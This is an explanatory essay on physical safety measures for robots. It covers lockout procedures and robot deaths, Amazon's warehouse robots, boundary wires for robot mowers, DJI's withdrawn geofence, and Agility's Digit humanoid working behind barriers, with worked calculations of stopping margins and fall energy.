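To lock out a machine, a worker cuts off its energy supply at the isolating switch, locks the switch in the off position with a personal padlock and keeps the key. They then release any stored energy, such as compressed air or the weight of a raised arm, and try to start the machine to check that it won't run. When several people go in, each adds a padlock, so the power can't come back on until the last of them has come out.

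State inspectors said a lockout device could have halted the machine when Holbrook went in, the Associated Press reported. Its location matters because, in the procedure the District Court describes, the lock held a zone's door open and the controller kept the robots in that zone stopped. A lock on the zone 150 door would have left the robots in zones 130 and 140 running. Requesting entry to zone 140 and locking its door open would have protected her. So would cutting all power to the line, but she needed power in the zone 150 robot to drive it off the wall. The safe way to do this kind of job is to lock out the neighbouring robots and move the stuck one at reduced speed, using the enabling switch on its pendant.

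An interlock detects whether a gate is open, but someone can be inside with the gate closed. Michigan State University's *Case 318* describes the death of a 38-year-old weld technician who was kneeling in front of a parts rack when a transfer robot started. Coworkers found that the gate he had probably used was closed, with its key in the interlock and the line in automatic. He had not put his padlock on the key. In December 2024, according to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, entrance sensors stopped a robot when an 18-year-old went in to clean a sensor, but a coworker who did not know he was there reset the machine from the control panel. The interlock had stopped the robot, and a padlock with its key in the young man's pocket would have kept it stopped.

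People also get into cells without using the gate. BHHC Safety Center's *Warehouse Automation Robots AGVs and Worker Interaction* reproduces an OSHA account of a 2004 death in a cell whose interlocked gates were found closed afterwards. The worker may have climbed the fence or crawled through a conveyor opening.

Penalties for failing to lock out a robot vary widely. In June 2016 Regina Elsea and three coworkers entered a robot cell at a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama, to clear a sensor fault. Nobody had locked out the machinery, and a robot started up and crushed Elsea. Mahoning Matters reports that her employer, AJIN USA, pleaded guilty to a criminal charge in 2020 and had to pay $1.5 million in fines and restitution, more than 200 times the fine proposed for Ventra.

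### Robot deaths in the United States, 1992 to 2017

Deaths like Holbrook's are rare. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41, or about 1.6 a year. Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched the descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. MIOSHA, Michigan's workplace safety agency, lists 29 deaths for 2015, and Holbrook's is the only one whose description mentions a robot.

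Secondary sources give other totals. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) reported that NIOSH had identified 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, 20 more than Layne counted over a longer period. Layne included only confirmed cases, which may explain part of the gap. He thinks his own count is probably too low, because the search missed terms such as "manipulator" and some descriptions were brief. Counting search results would not give a reliable total either, because OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" include an employee who died of natural causes.

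Stationary robots accounted for 34 of Layne's 41 deaths and mobile ones for seven. Of the 30 descriptions that named the type of robot, six involved robots serving die-casting or injection-moulding machines, four involved forklifts, four involved welding robots and three involved presses. In 32 cases a robot moving under its own power made contact with the person. At least 24 people died during robot maintenance. Of the 17 descriptions that named the maintenance task, 12 mentioned clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting, the same kind of work Holbrook was doing.

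Deaths hardly changed over time, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. Annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 over nearly the same period, so the risk per robot may have fallen. Calculating that risk would require a count of robots in use in the United States, which Layne doesn't give. His figures also mostly describe conventional industrial robots. Seven deaths involved mobile machines, but without knowing how many of these were running, we can't tell from so few deaths whether they are safer or more dangerous than arms bolted to the floor.

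## Amazon's warehouse robots, which navigate by markers on the floor

A wheeled robot can be useful without being able to find its way around a whole building. Mick Mountz founded Kiva Systems in 2003, after seeing the online grocer Webvan struggle with the cost of filling orders. Kiva built small robots that carry shelves to workers and navigate only on floors that technicians have covered with coded markers. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 for $775 million, according to Automated Warehouse's *A decade after acquiring Kiva, Amazon unveils its first AMR*, and still uses robots that carry shelves this way.

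Kiva's first permanent installation opened in 2006 in a Staples office-supply warehouse in Pennsylvania. Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz (2008), in *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*, report that workers there filled orders more than twice as fast as colleagues using the old conveyors. All three worked for Kiva, so this is the seller's own figure. They add that the system was practical because a controlled, known environment made the robots much easier to design.

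### How a robot fetches a shelf

The shelves, called pods, stand in blocks in the middle of the floor, and people work at stations around the edge. Control Design describes a system at the shoe retailer Zappos with about 70 robots, a dozen stations and more than 3,000 pods. Enright and Wurman (2011), in *Optimization and Coordinated Autonomy in Mobile Fulfillment Systems*, mention one site with 1,000 robots. A delivery works like this:

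1. Central software chooses a robot, a station and a pod that holds the item.
2. A program assigned to that robot plans a route across the floor, which it treats as a grid of cells. It uses A*, a standard search method that tries the most promising routes first.
3. The robot reserves the first stretch of the route, sets off, and reserves further stretches as it goes.
4. A camera photographs the markers on the floor, and software uses their codes to correct the robot's estimate of its position.
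5. The robot drives under the pod, lifts it about five centimetres and carries it to the queue at the station.
6. A laser pointer shows the worker which item to take, and the robot then parks the pod in a free space.

*System and method for managing mobile drive units*, a Kiva patent, describes a rule that prevents collisions by letting a robot move along a stretch of floor only while it holds the reservation for that stretch. A reservation resembles the renewable permission that a supervisor could give an autonomous robot, but it limits distance instead of time. If the radio link fails, a robot that has reserved three metres should stop within that distance. But the rule exists only in software, so it does not restrain a robot whose software an intruder has replaced.

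### When the markers are missing

Between markers, the robot uses dead reckoning: it counts the turns of its wheels and calculates where they should have taken it. Small errors build up quickly. Suppose the two wheels are a distance w apart and one rolls a fraction e further than the software assumes. The robot then turns slightly as it drives, and after a distance s it is off course by about:

sideways error = e × s² / (2w)

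Without markers, a robot with wheels half a metre apart and an error of 0.5% would be 5 millimetres off course after one metre, 50 centimetres after ten metres and 4.5 metres after 30. At ten metres, a robot carrying a pod 90 centimetres wide would be halfway into the next lane. A marker every metre would keep the error to millimetres.

The Kiva engineers do not describe what their robots do when markers are missing. A cautious design would let a robot pass one dirty marker but stop it after it missed two or three in a row. Each marker would then reset a watchdog that measures distance travelled instead of time.

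Such a stop would again depend on software, so an intruder could keep the robot rolling. According to Dr. Web's *Amazon Robotics*, Hercules, Amazon's main shelf carrier, weighs 145 kilograms, carries up to 567 kilograms and travels at 5.5 kilometres per hour. At that speed it could cover about 90 metres in a minute and, fully loaded, would hit a fence with about 830 joules of energy, more than two thirds as much as the swinging arm in the earlier example. The fence therefore has to be strong enough to stop a robot as well as keep people out.

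### How people enter the robot floor

Workers have to enter the floor to pick up fallen goods, repair robots and clear traffic jams. One broken robot does not stop the others, so orders keep moving, but many machines may still be running when someone walks in. Amanda Taillon, who did this job at an Amazon warehouse in Connecticut, told Fortune (2019) that she could hear the robots moving but couldn't see them.

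Workers used to mark the grid cells where they would be, and the traffic software sent robots around those cells, as Brad Porter of Amazon Robotics explained in Retail Gazette. Kiva had used the same method when an electrician needed to drive a lift onto the floor to reach the rafters. The method protects people only if they mark the right cells and stay inside them.

Amazon's Robotic Tech Vest, an electronic belt with braces, creates a protected area that moves with the wearer. Fortune reported that the vest stops the nearest robots and makes others slow down or change their routes. TechCrunch described an early rollout at more than 25 sites. Amazon says 25 to 30 people wear the vest in a single shift at one Californian warehouse.

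Unlike a hardwired gate switch, the vest has to send a signal to stop the robots. If its battery runs out, the traffic software may receive the same information as it would if the floor were empty. A worker can also forget to activate the vest. Wanda Holbrook died in a similar situation, because the controller had no signal that anyone was in the zone. Engineers could have each vest send a regular "heartbeat" signal and have the system stop nearby robots when that signal disappears, but no such check appears in these accounts.

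If the vest fails, the next protection is the robot's own obstacle detection. Enright and Wurman describe sensors on the front and back of Kiva's robots. *System and method for coordinating movement of mobile drive units* claims a robot that stops for an object in its way unless the object is another robot moving in the same direction. The exception lets robots follow one another, but it relies on the software distinguishing robots from people.

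Obstacle detection also requires enough distance for the robot to stop. Suppose a robot moving at 5.5 kilometres per hour takes 0.2 seconds to respond, then slows by one metre per second each second because harder braking might topple the pod. It needs about 1.5 metres to stop. If someone steps out from behind a pod one metre ahead, the robot hits them at about one metre per second. A working vest reduces this danger by slowing the robot before the person comes into view.

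Texas Instruments, which supplies Amazon with chips, says in *Amazon Robotics and TI* (2024) that Hercules has Safety Integrity Level 2 certification. This level allows 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the same band as performance level d. That rate is low for one machine, but if 100,000 robots each had one such safety function and ran continuously, one of those functions would fail dangerously every 10 to 100 hours on average. An injury would still require a person to be in the way and the other protections to fail, but the operator of a fleet this size should expect such failures.

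### Proteus, a robot that works among people

An unnamed source quoted by Automated Warehouse called floors fenced off from people "more efficient – and often cheaper – when you can use them". But Amazon wanted a different robot for places where it couldn't reasonably separate people from the work, or where the work varied too much. In 2022 it introduced Proteus, which moves wheeled carts in the areas where packages leave the building.

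Proteus has a similar shape to the Kiva robots but can plan its way around people. It uses several kinds of sensor so that one can compensate if another fails. One is a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. John Enright, by then an engineer at Amazon, told The Robot Report how Proteus moves a cart. It drives to the general area, finds the cart with its lidar, makes a small S-shaped turn to line itself up and drives straight underneath. When it puts the cart down, it uses a marker on the floor to correct its position to the millimetre, but markers no longer limit where it can go.

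Proteus replaces the closed floor's main protection, the fence, with what Texas Instruments calls a "safety bubble", a zone around the robot. When a person comes near, Proteus changes its path. A separate part of its processors runs hardware checks and can shut the robot down if it finds a fault. Proteus also has Level 2 certification, but the company publishes no collision figures or test results with this account. A fence keeps people and robots apart even when a sensor fails to detect someone. Without one, Proteus has to detect people and respond in time on every trip. If the robot is hijacked, its safety depends on whether the intruder can change the software that maintains the bubble.

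FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* reports that a new version of Proteus will work throughout Amazon's warehouses instead of only near the docks. Amazon is testing it in its laboratories and expects to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* reports that workers will give it instructions in ordinary language. A misunderstood instruction could then send it to the wrong part of the building, whereas the old version could at worst go to the wrong part of the dock.

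Amazon now operates more than a million robots. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) lists Hercules and Titan, which carry shelves, as well as Proteus and the robotic arms Robin, Cardinal, Sparrow and Vulcan. Amazon expects the number of arms to more than double this year. Business News This Week's *Long-Term Employment Outlook for Amazon Employees in the Robot Era* reports that the robots work at more than 300 sites. Neither report breaks down the total by model, so it isn't clear how many robots still work on closed floors.

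### Injuries among the people at the stations

The best evidence on injuries in these warehouses comes from *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), which found 40% fewer severe injuries with robots but 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries were those that made people miss work. Non-severe injuries, such as many sprains and strains, often led to lighter duties instead. An earlier version used annual records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, but Business News This Week reports that the published version covers 2016 to 2019. Amazon chose which warehouses would get robots, so other differences between the sites may explain part of the result.

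Robots take over long walks and heavy lifting, which probably explains the fall in severe injuries. The remaining work is faster and more repetitive. *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), a summary from Greenwood's university, George Mason, says that in some cases workers with robots had to pick items two to three times as fast as those without. Wurman and colleagues designed the Kiva system to present a new shelf face every six seconds. A worker who takes one item each time picks 600 an hour, or 4,800 in eight hours of continuous work.

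The timing of injuries supports this explanation. The earlier version of the study compared sprains and strains with injuries such as cuts and fractures, at sites with and without robots, in busy and ordinary periods. Around Black Friday and Amazon's Prime Day sale, sprains and strains increased more at the robotic sites. A fixed difference between the buildings, such as their layout, would not by itself explain an increase during busy periods.

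Other figures appear to contradict the fall in severe injuries. Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) covered an investigation by Reveal, a journalism organisation, which found that serious injuries were more than 50% more common at warehouses with robots. But the account in the AI Incident Database shows that Reveal's definition included injuries that led only to job restrictions. Burtch and colleagues count those as non-severe. Suppose a warehouse without robots has r non-severe injuries for every severe one. Applying their two percentages to the combined rate multiplies it by:

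(0.6 + 1.77r) / (1 + r)

The combined rate rises whenever r is above about 0.5, so it can rise even as severe injuries fall. r would have to be about 3.3 to reach Reveal's 50%. If restricted-duty injuries were less common than that, differences between the sites or between the two methods must account for the rest.

Amazon's own figures for 2022 are more favourable. GeekWire's *New robots are making Amazon’s warehouses more efficient* reports that robotic sites had a 15% lower rate of recordable injuries and an 18% lower rate of injuries that led to lost working time. Amazon did not say how many sites it compared. The lower rate of lost-time injuries is consistent with the fall in severe injuries, but the lower overall rate could reflect either a real improvement since 2019 or a different mix of warehouses. If the sites without robots handled heavier goods, for example, they would have more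 injuries anyway.

Separating people from robots does not prevent injuries caused by the pace of work, so a safety case that covered only collisions would miss them. A worker at a station outside the robot floor can strain a shoulder even when every robot, fence, sensor and vest works perfectly. George Mason University's summary recommends realistic targets, task rotation and better job design.

### How easily the missing ability can return

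A Kiva robot is of little use outside its prepared floor. It can't look for a door, and its two drive wheels can't climb stairs. If it got past the fence, it could hit someone or block a corridor, but it couldn't search the building for a particular room. Engineers call this kind of limited design least functionality, and RAND has proposed it as a policy for robots.

The robots can travel only where the floor has been prepared, so extending that floor extends their work area. In an early trial at a sweets warehouse, Kiva's robots spread through doorways into three rooms, and the company used automated lifts to move them between levels. *Automated floor expansion using an unmanned fiducial marker placement unit* (Aggarwal, 2020), an Amazon patent, describes a driverless machine that lays new markers. *Continuous navigation for unmanned drive units* (Palamarchuk and Wurman, 2016) describes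 replacing separate markers with a pattern across the floor, which the robot matches to a stored map. If scratches and stains on ordinary concrete could serve as the pattern, the robot would not need a prepared floor.

The strength of the limit depends on what the robot is missing:

| Missing part | How someone could add it | Could an intruder do it over a network? |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the area outside | Load a file | Yes |
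| Route-finding software | Install an update | Yes |
| Markers outside the area | Lay them on the floor | Only by using a machine that lays them |
| Sensors that cover the room | Fit new hardware | No |
| Legs or a base that can climb | Rebuild the robot | No |

Limited navigation also does little to protect people inside the marked area. An intruder who controlled the traffic software could cancel the protected area around a worker and use the floor markers to send robots there accurately. Obstacle detection would then be the only protection left, and only if the intruder couldn't switch it off.

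A general-purpose robot is harder to limit in this way than a Kiva robot. It needs cameras and arms for its work, and perhaps legs, so designers may be able to leave out only the map and the route-finding software, which an update could add later. Training data might also give a learned controller some unintended ability to navigate. Designers could make the limit harder to remove by giving the robot a base that cannot cross a raised sill, or cameras that see only the workbench, but the robot could not then do some of the jobs that justify buying a general-purpose one.

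## Robot mowers held by a wire and drones held by a software map

Amazon's shelf-carrying robots work behind a fence. Robot lawnmowers and drones work outdoors, often without a fence, so they need another kind of boundary. Many mowers detect a wire around the lawn. Drones from the Chinese company DJI used a geofence, a boundary defined by map coordinates and enforced by software, until DJI withdrew it in the United States in January 2025.

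### How the wire works

The wire forms a loop that begins and ends at the mower's charging station, which sends coded pulses of current through it. When the current runs clockwise as seen from above, it creates a magnetic field that points down inside the loop and up outside it. A coil in the mower picks up the pulses, and the field's direction shows which side of the wire the mower is on.

Early designs measured only the strength of the signal, which rises near the wire on both sides. The patent *Electronic bordering system* explains that a mower sliding across the wire would turn away from it as usual and so head further out. It would stop after about four metres, when the signal became too weak.

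Even a mower that reads the signal's direction will register the whole lawn as outside if the owner connects the wire backwards. The mower then reports an error, as Husqvarna's *Outside work area* explains. This mistake is fairly harmless because the mower normally starts inside the loop. But if someone put it down on the pavement, the reversed signal would make it register the pavement as lawn.

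A broken wire carries no signal, so the mower stops until somebody repairs the wire. According to Robomow, a mower maker, the usual causes are a spade, a scarifier (a machine that rakes out moss), a foot caught on the cable, and the mower itself. Husqvarna's *No loop signal* adds two other causes of a lost signal, unplugged power supplies and blown house fuses. All of these faults stop the mower because it may run only while it receives a signal. A cut wire stops the robot in a fenced cell for the same reason.

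The boundary wire provides a signal to the mower's computer, which then has to stop the wheels. The wire doesn't carry the motor's power or open a contactor, as the gate circuit does. So although the wire is a physical object, keeping the mower inside it usually depends on software.

### What the safety standard requires

The international standard for robot mowers is IEC 60335-2-107. SIST's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), the Slovenian edition of a European amendment that follows the international text, sets these limits for a mower running automatically:

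- It may cross the boundary by no more than its own length.
- If it loses a signal that it needs to recognise the area, it may travel no more than one metre, and its blades must stop within five seconds.
- If someone lifts or tilts it far enough to trigger a sensor, its blades must stop within two seconds.
- If someone places it outside the area, it may not operate more than one metre from the boundary.

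A mower moving at half a metre per second covers its permitted metre in two seconds, so its wheels have to stop well before the deadline for stopping its blades. Some overshoot is normal. Husqvarna says in a manual that the front of its mower always passes the wire by a set distance before it turns, so the company asks for at least 35 centimetres between the wire and a slope or obstacle.

The standard can allow a mower to cross the boundary by a whole machine length because it also limits impact energy to 5 joules, the energy of a 10-kilogram mower moving at one metre per second. A 70-kilogram robot walking at the same speed has 35 joules, and a fully loaded Amazon Hercules has about 830. Builders of larger robots therefore can't simply copy the mower's boundary tolerance.

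The blades are the greater danger. BSI's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015) records that the British committee voted against the European standard and considered the lift sensor's 60-degree operating angle too large. The later international edition, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2021), includes tests with probes that represent the feet of standing and kneeling children.

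Testers also introduce electronic faults one at a time. With a fault, the mower may travel twice as far and take twice as long to stop its blades, and a person must then restart the blades by hand. These tests do not cover hijacking.

### Mowers without a wire

The standard also allows a "pre-programmed area" in place of a wire, which appeals mainly because it saves work. *Edge Coverage Path Planning for Robot Mowing* (2022) notes that laying a border wire is slow and boring, and that this has encouraged research into cameras. Without a wire, the owner also has no breaks to find and can redraw the boundary around a new flower bed without digging. Easier installation should also help the maker sell mowers.

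Most satellite-guided machines need more than ordinary GPS. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of satellite signals. *AI for Green Spaces* (2026), which describes a litter-collecting robot for parks, gives an error of up to 4.9 metres in the best conditions, and *Sensors for Mobile Robots* (2022) gives 5 to 15 metres, depending on the surroundings. With errors this large, a mower could be in the neighbour's garden while its software showed it in the middle of the lawn.

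Real-time kinematic positioning (RTK) removes most of the error with a second receiver, the base station, at a known location. The atmosphere delays the signals to both receivers by almost the same amount, so the robot can use the base station's measurements to correct its own. Both receivers also measure the phase of the radio wave, which is how far through its cycle the wave is when it arrives. The wave most GPS receivers use is about 19 centimetres long, so a small fraction of a cycle corresponds to a centimetre or less. *AI for Green Spaces* gives an accuracy of one centimetre if the base station is within ten kilometres.

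The correction doesn't help if the robot can't receive the satellite signals properly. *Row-sensing Templates* (2021) describes driving a robot between rows of apricot trees in California, where tall canopies and foliage made RTK unreliable. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) cites a test in which corrections brought the error below a metre under a forest canopy, but the receiver was standing still. Satellite positioning generally doesn't work indoors, which rules it out for most general-purpose robots.

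A mower can use a camera to detect the edge of the grass. *Edge Coverage Path Planning for Robot Mowing* describes methods that classify the texture of an image or use a camera with a line of infrared light. Such a mower needs no map of the garden's edge, but its boundary is wherever the software stops recognising grass. If two lawns meet without a path or hedge between them, there is no visible edge to detect.

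### How much margin a position error requires

A mower with a virtual boundary must begin to stop before it reaches the real one. The margin has to cover the error in its position, the distance it travels before it acts on a new position, and its braking distance:

margin = position error + speed × (time between positions + response time) + braking distance

In the table below, the mower moves at half a metre per second, responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes in 5 centimetres. The lawn measures 20 by 10 metres, and the mower keeps the full margin on every side. The half-metre error under trees is an assumption.

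| Positioning | Error | Positions per second | Margin | Lawn it can mow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPS | 4.9 m | 1 | 5.55 m | none |
| RTK | 0.01 m | 1 | 0.66 m | 81% |
| RTK | 0.01 m | 10 | 0.21 m | 94% |
| RTK under trees | 0.5 m | 10 | 0.70 m | 80% |

With ordinary GPS, the margins from the two long sides meet in the middle and leave nothing to mow. RTK solves that, but the robot in *AI for Green Spaces* received one RTK position per second. At that rate the margin is still 66 centimetres, including the 50 centimetres the mower travels between updates. Designers can fill the gaps between updates with a gyroscope, which measures rotation, and the dead reckoning that Amazon's robots use between floor markers.

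An owner who wants the edges cut could draw the virtual boundary along the edge of the lawn and let the mower overshoot. For a mower 60 centimetres long, the overshoot in the second row of the table would exceed the standard's limit by 6 centimetres, while the overshoot in the third row would be well within it.

The calculation assumes that the error never exceeds the figure in the table, but published accuracies usually describe typical conditions. A signal that bounces off a house wall arrives late and can shift the calculated position by metres. The mower is still receiving a signal, so the rule about lost signals doesn't stop it. Someone with a transmitter could also shift the position by sending false satellite signals, whereas jamming the real ones should only make the mower stop. A cautious design compares the satellite position with the wheel count and stops the mower if they disagree.

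### DJI's geofence and its withdrawal

DJI introduced its geofence in 2013, when few countries had detailed rules for drones. DJI (2025) describes it as a voluntary feature meant to keep pilots from entering restricted airspace unintentionally. The software compared the drone's position, found by satellite navigation, with a list of zones. According to Videomaker's *DJI removes geofencing No Fly Zones*, these included airports, power plants, government buildings such as the White House, and temporary zones around emergencies such as wildfires.

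Some pilots had good reasons to fly in these places, such as inspecting a runway. In less sensitive zones, a pilot with a verified DJI account could unlock the drone and accept responsibility for the flight. For the most restricted zones, the pilot had to send DJI proof of permission and load the unlock the company issued. Both the aviation authority and a private manufacturer were therefore deciding who could fly near an airport.

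DJI began to replace blocking flights with warning pilots in January 2024, in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. It did the same in the United States on 13 January 2025, when its flight apps switched from the company's own zones to data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the former no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones". A pilot who flies into one sees an alert. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) points out that the pilot can bypass it. The law did not change, and pilots still need the FAA's authorisation.

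DJI argued that the person flying the drone bears final responsibility, and that regulators now publish their own maps and enforce their own rules. In Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, DJI's policy chief, Adam Welsh, pointed to Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast its identity and position so that the authorities can trace the pilot. Remote ID can discourage careless pilots and help the authorities punish reckless ones, but it doesn't physically keep a drone away from a runway.

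The timing drew criticism. PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025) called the move surprising because Washington was considering a ban on DJI and drones were interfering with the response to the Los Angeles wildfires. Days earlier, a DJI drone had hit a firefighting aircraft. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* warned that hundreds of sensitive sites might now need their own defences against drones. Hunterbrook has an investment affiliate, so it may have a financial interest in the companies it covers.

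The collision supports the critics' view that some pilots ignore the rules. But it happened while DJI was still blocking flights in the United States, so the geofence did not prevent it. One possible reason is that a temporary zone works only on drones that have received it.

Counts of drones entering restricted areas before and after the change would be better evidence. Some European countries had already had warnings for a year by January 2025, but DJI's announcement gives no such counts for them. The American criticism came within days of the update, too early to measure its effect. It is therefore unclear how many flights the geofence had prevented.

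### What happens when the boundary is missing

The mower and the drone follow opposite rules:

mower may run = signal received AND signal shows "inside"

drone may fly = NOT (position inside a listed zone)

The mower may not run if it loses the wire's signal, but the drone may fly in any zone that is missing from its list of restrictions. DJI's rule made sense for a machine that may fly in most places, but a robot with a fixed work area needs the mower's rule, so that it may not move anywhere when data is missing.

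A mower is also easier to stop safely, because it is harmless once its wheels and blades are still, whereas a drone that cuts its motors falls. DJI's drones instead fly back by themselves if they lose contact with the controller, which depends on more software and working positioning.

The three boundaries also differ in who can change them:

| | Boundary wire | Mower's virtual boundary | DJI's former geofence |
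|---|---|---|---|
| If the boundary data is missing | Mower stops | Mower must stop | Drone can fly |
| Who can move the boundary | Someone at the lawn | Owner or maker, by software | DJI, by software |
| Can an update remove it from a whole fleet? | Only by making the mowers ignore the wire | Yes | Yes |

DJI's update spread as each operator connected the app to the internet and tapped "Update". The drones' limits changed because the manufacturer had changed its policy, so a safety case based on the old geofence would have needed to consider policy changes as well as hacking and malfunction. The mower standard offers a little protection against such changes by requiring a mower whose programmed area has changed to go through a restart procedure before it runs automatically. This alerts the owner to the change but doesn't prevent it.

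An intruder can't remove a boundary wire over the internet, as they might a software map, but they might still install software that ignores it. To prevent this, a designer could connect the mower's receiver to a separate circuit that keeps the motor's power on only while it detects the "inside" signal. No update to the task software could then cancel the boundary, so the wire would mark a true hardwired zone.

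The same arrangement could work indoors, with a loop under a factory floor and a receiver on a general-purpose robot. The robot would need room to stop, as the mower does, and its receiver would have to be sealed so that the robot couldn't open it with its hands. Someone could lay a second loop and copy the signal, but they would have to enter the building to do it.

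## A humanoid working behind a barrier, and the rules for letting it out

Unlike a mower, a robot on two legs can fall on someone when it stops. Digit, a humanoid from the Oregon company Agility Robotics, has therefore worked behind barriers at every customer site. In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it plans to sell for use without barriers.

### What Digit does behind its barrier

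Digit carries bins and baskets over short distances. InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026) dates the robot's first permanent commercial job to 2024, at a warehouse of the logistics company GXO in Atlanta. At the German company Schaeffler's car-parts factory, Digit carries 25-pound (11-kilogram) baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor belt, taking about a minute per trip. Stacker's sponsored article *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses* reports that Digit moves containers to conveyor belts at Amazon in three shifts a day, with breaks for charging. Toyota's Canadian manufacturing company is also a customer.

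These jobs suit a closed cell because the robot picks up and puts down its loads in the same few places. The work was still less regular than Agility expected. According to ZDNet Korea, Kevin Reese, the company's principal robot safety engineer, told a conference in Seoul that Digit had to learn to stack surplus goods to one side. He also said a learned foot-placement model had made the robot about 20% more efficient.

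Agility says Digit works at nine customer facilities and has run for more than 65,000 hours (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). Deploid, a robot directory, reported in a November 2025 headline that Digit had moved 100,000 bins. Dividing the bins by the hours would not give a fair hourly rate, because the hours cover ten more months and perhaps more sites. Neither figure comes with a count of falls, emergency stops or times when a person had to help.

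The hours are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If a machine runs for n hours without a dangerous failure, we can be 95% confident that its dangerous failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Even if Digit had no dangerous failures in its 65,000 hours, that would only put its rate below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which falls in performance level a, the lowest. To show level d from experience alone, Agility would need three million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 150 robots running 20 hours a day would take almost three years to log that many. Digit also worked behind barriers, so its hours are little evidence of how it would behave with people beside it.

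### The wall and the stop

Descriptions of the barrier differ. McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview about Digit, describes barriers about waist high. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Claims Journal that nobody could put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needed a "10-by-20" set of plexiglass walls. If he meant feet, the 150 enclosures would take up about 2,800 square metres.

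A low barrier keeps people out, but it may not contain a fall. Suppose the robot tips over like a stiff pole of height L, with its feet at a distance d from a barrier of height h. Its head will come down on the far side unless:

d ≥ √(L² − h²)

A robot 1.8 metres tall would have to stay at least 1.5 metres from a barrier one metre high. In a cell ten feet (three metres) wide, that confines it to the centre line. A narrow cell therefore needs walls nearly as tall as the robot and strong enough to stop its fall.

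Agility doesn't say in its accounts what happens when somebody enters the cell. The Digit at Schaeffler's factory can't detect people, so the cell has to detect them. A cautious builder would connect a gate switch or light curtain to the robot's safety controller, which would bring Digit to a controlled stop before anyone could reach it.

Agility needed several attempts to build such a stop. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot. Its response to a lost connection would have been safe for a bolted-down arm, but it created a new danger by making Digit fall over.

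The company then moved the safety controller inside the robot, where it can intervene if the main computer has a fault or makes a bad decision. It also added a Category 1 stop, which brings Digit to rest before cutting the power, including when the robot loses its connection. Staff at the site can also intervene with a pendant. The Robot Report lists performance level d for the safety controller's functions, which is again a company claim. Agility concluded that these measures still could not guarantee people's safety, and kept the barrier.

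The barrier guards against malfunction better than against hijacking. None of these accounts reports a test of the walls against a robot that tries to get out. If an intruder got Digit past the walls, the robot could go much further than an Amazon shelf carrier, because it can use the same stairs and corridors as people.

### How much energy a fall releases

Small humanoids dance beside visitors at trade fairs, so it is tempting to assume that a larger one needs only a little more care. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who built humanoids at MIT and now works for a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, disputes this. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, argues that a robot twice as tall is at least eight times as dangerous in one important respect, the energy its motors must supply to keep it balanced. His argument has four steps:

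1. Multiply every length of the robot by s. Its volume, and so its mass, grows by s³.
2. Force equals mass times acceleration, so giving the larger robot the same acceleration takes s³ times the force. Brooks concludes that it also takes s³ times the energy.
3. A robot 50% taller therefore needs 1.5³, or about 3.4, times the energy, and a robot twice as tall needs 2³, or eight times.
4. The strength of a leg depends on its cross-section, which grows only by s². The larger robot therefore needs proportionally thicker legs, which add more mass and push the figure above eight.

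The second step leaves something out. Energy is force times distance, and the distances have also grown by s. Eight is correct if the larger robot's limbs move at the same speed as the smaller one's, because kinetic energy then grows only with the mass. But a taller robot also falls from higher up. The energy of its fall is:

E = m × g × h

Here m is the mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is how far the centre of mass drops. Mass scales with s³ and h with s, so the energy scales with s⁴. Doubling the robot's height multiplies the energy of a fall by 16, before counting any extra mass from thicker legs.

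The table compares Digit 5 with an imaginary half-size copy. It treats each robot as a stiff, uniform pole that tips over from its feet.

| | Half-size copy | Digit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.9 m | 1.8 m |
| Mass | 16 kg | 129 kg |
| Drop of the centre of mass | 0.45 m | 0.9 m |
| Energy of the fall | about 70 joules | about 1,150 joules |
| Speed of the head at the floor | 5.2 m/s | 7.3 m/s |

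The full-size robot's fall has almost as much energy as the swinging industrial arm in the earlier example, and 230 times the 5 joules the mower standard allows for an impact. A real robot would bend and perhaps catch itself, so these figures are rough.

Real robots also don't grow in proportion. An earlier Digit weighed 65 kilograms and stood 1.75 metres tall. Scaling it up to the height of Digit 5 would give a robot of about 72 kilograms, but Digit 5 weighs 129. Among other changes, it has new legs and can lift 50 pounds (23 kilograms) instead of 35. Digit 5, which Agility wants to take out of its cell, therefore falls with about twice the energy of the earlier model, which stayed inside.

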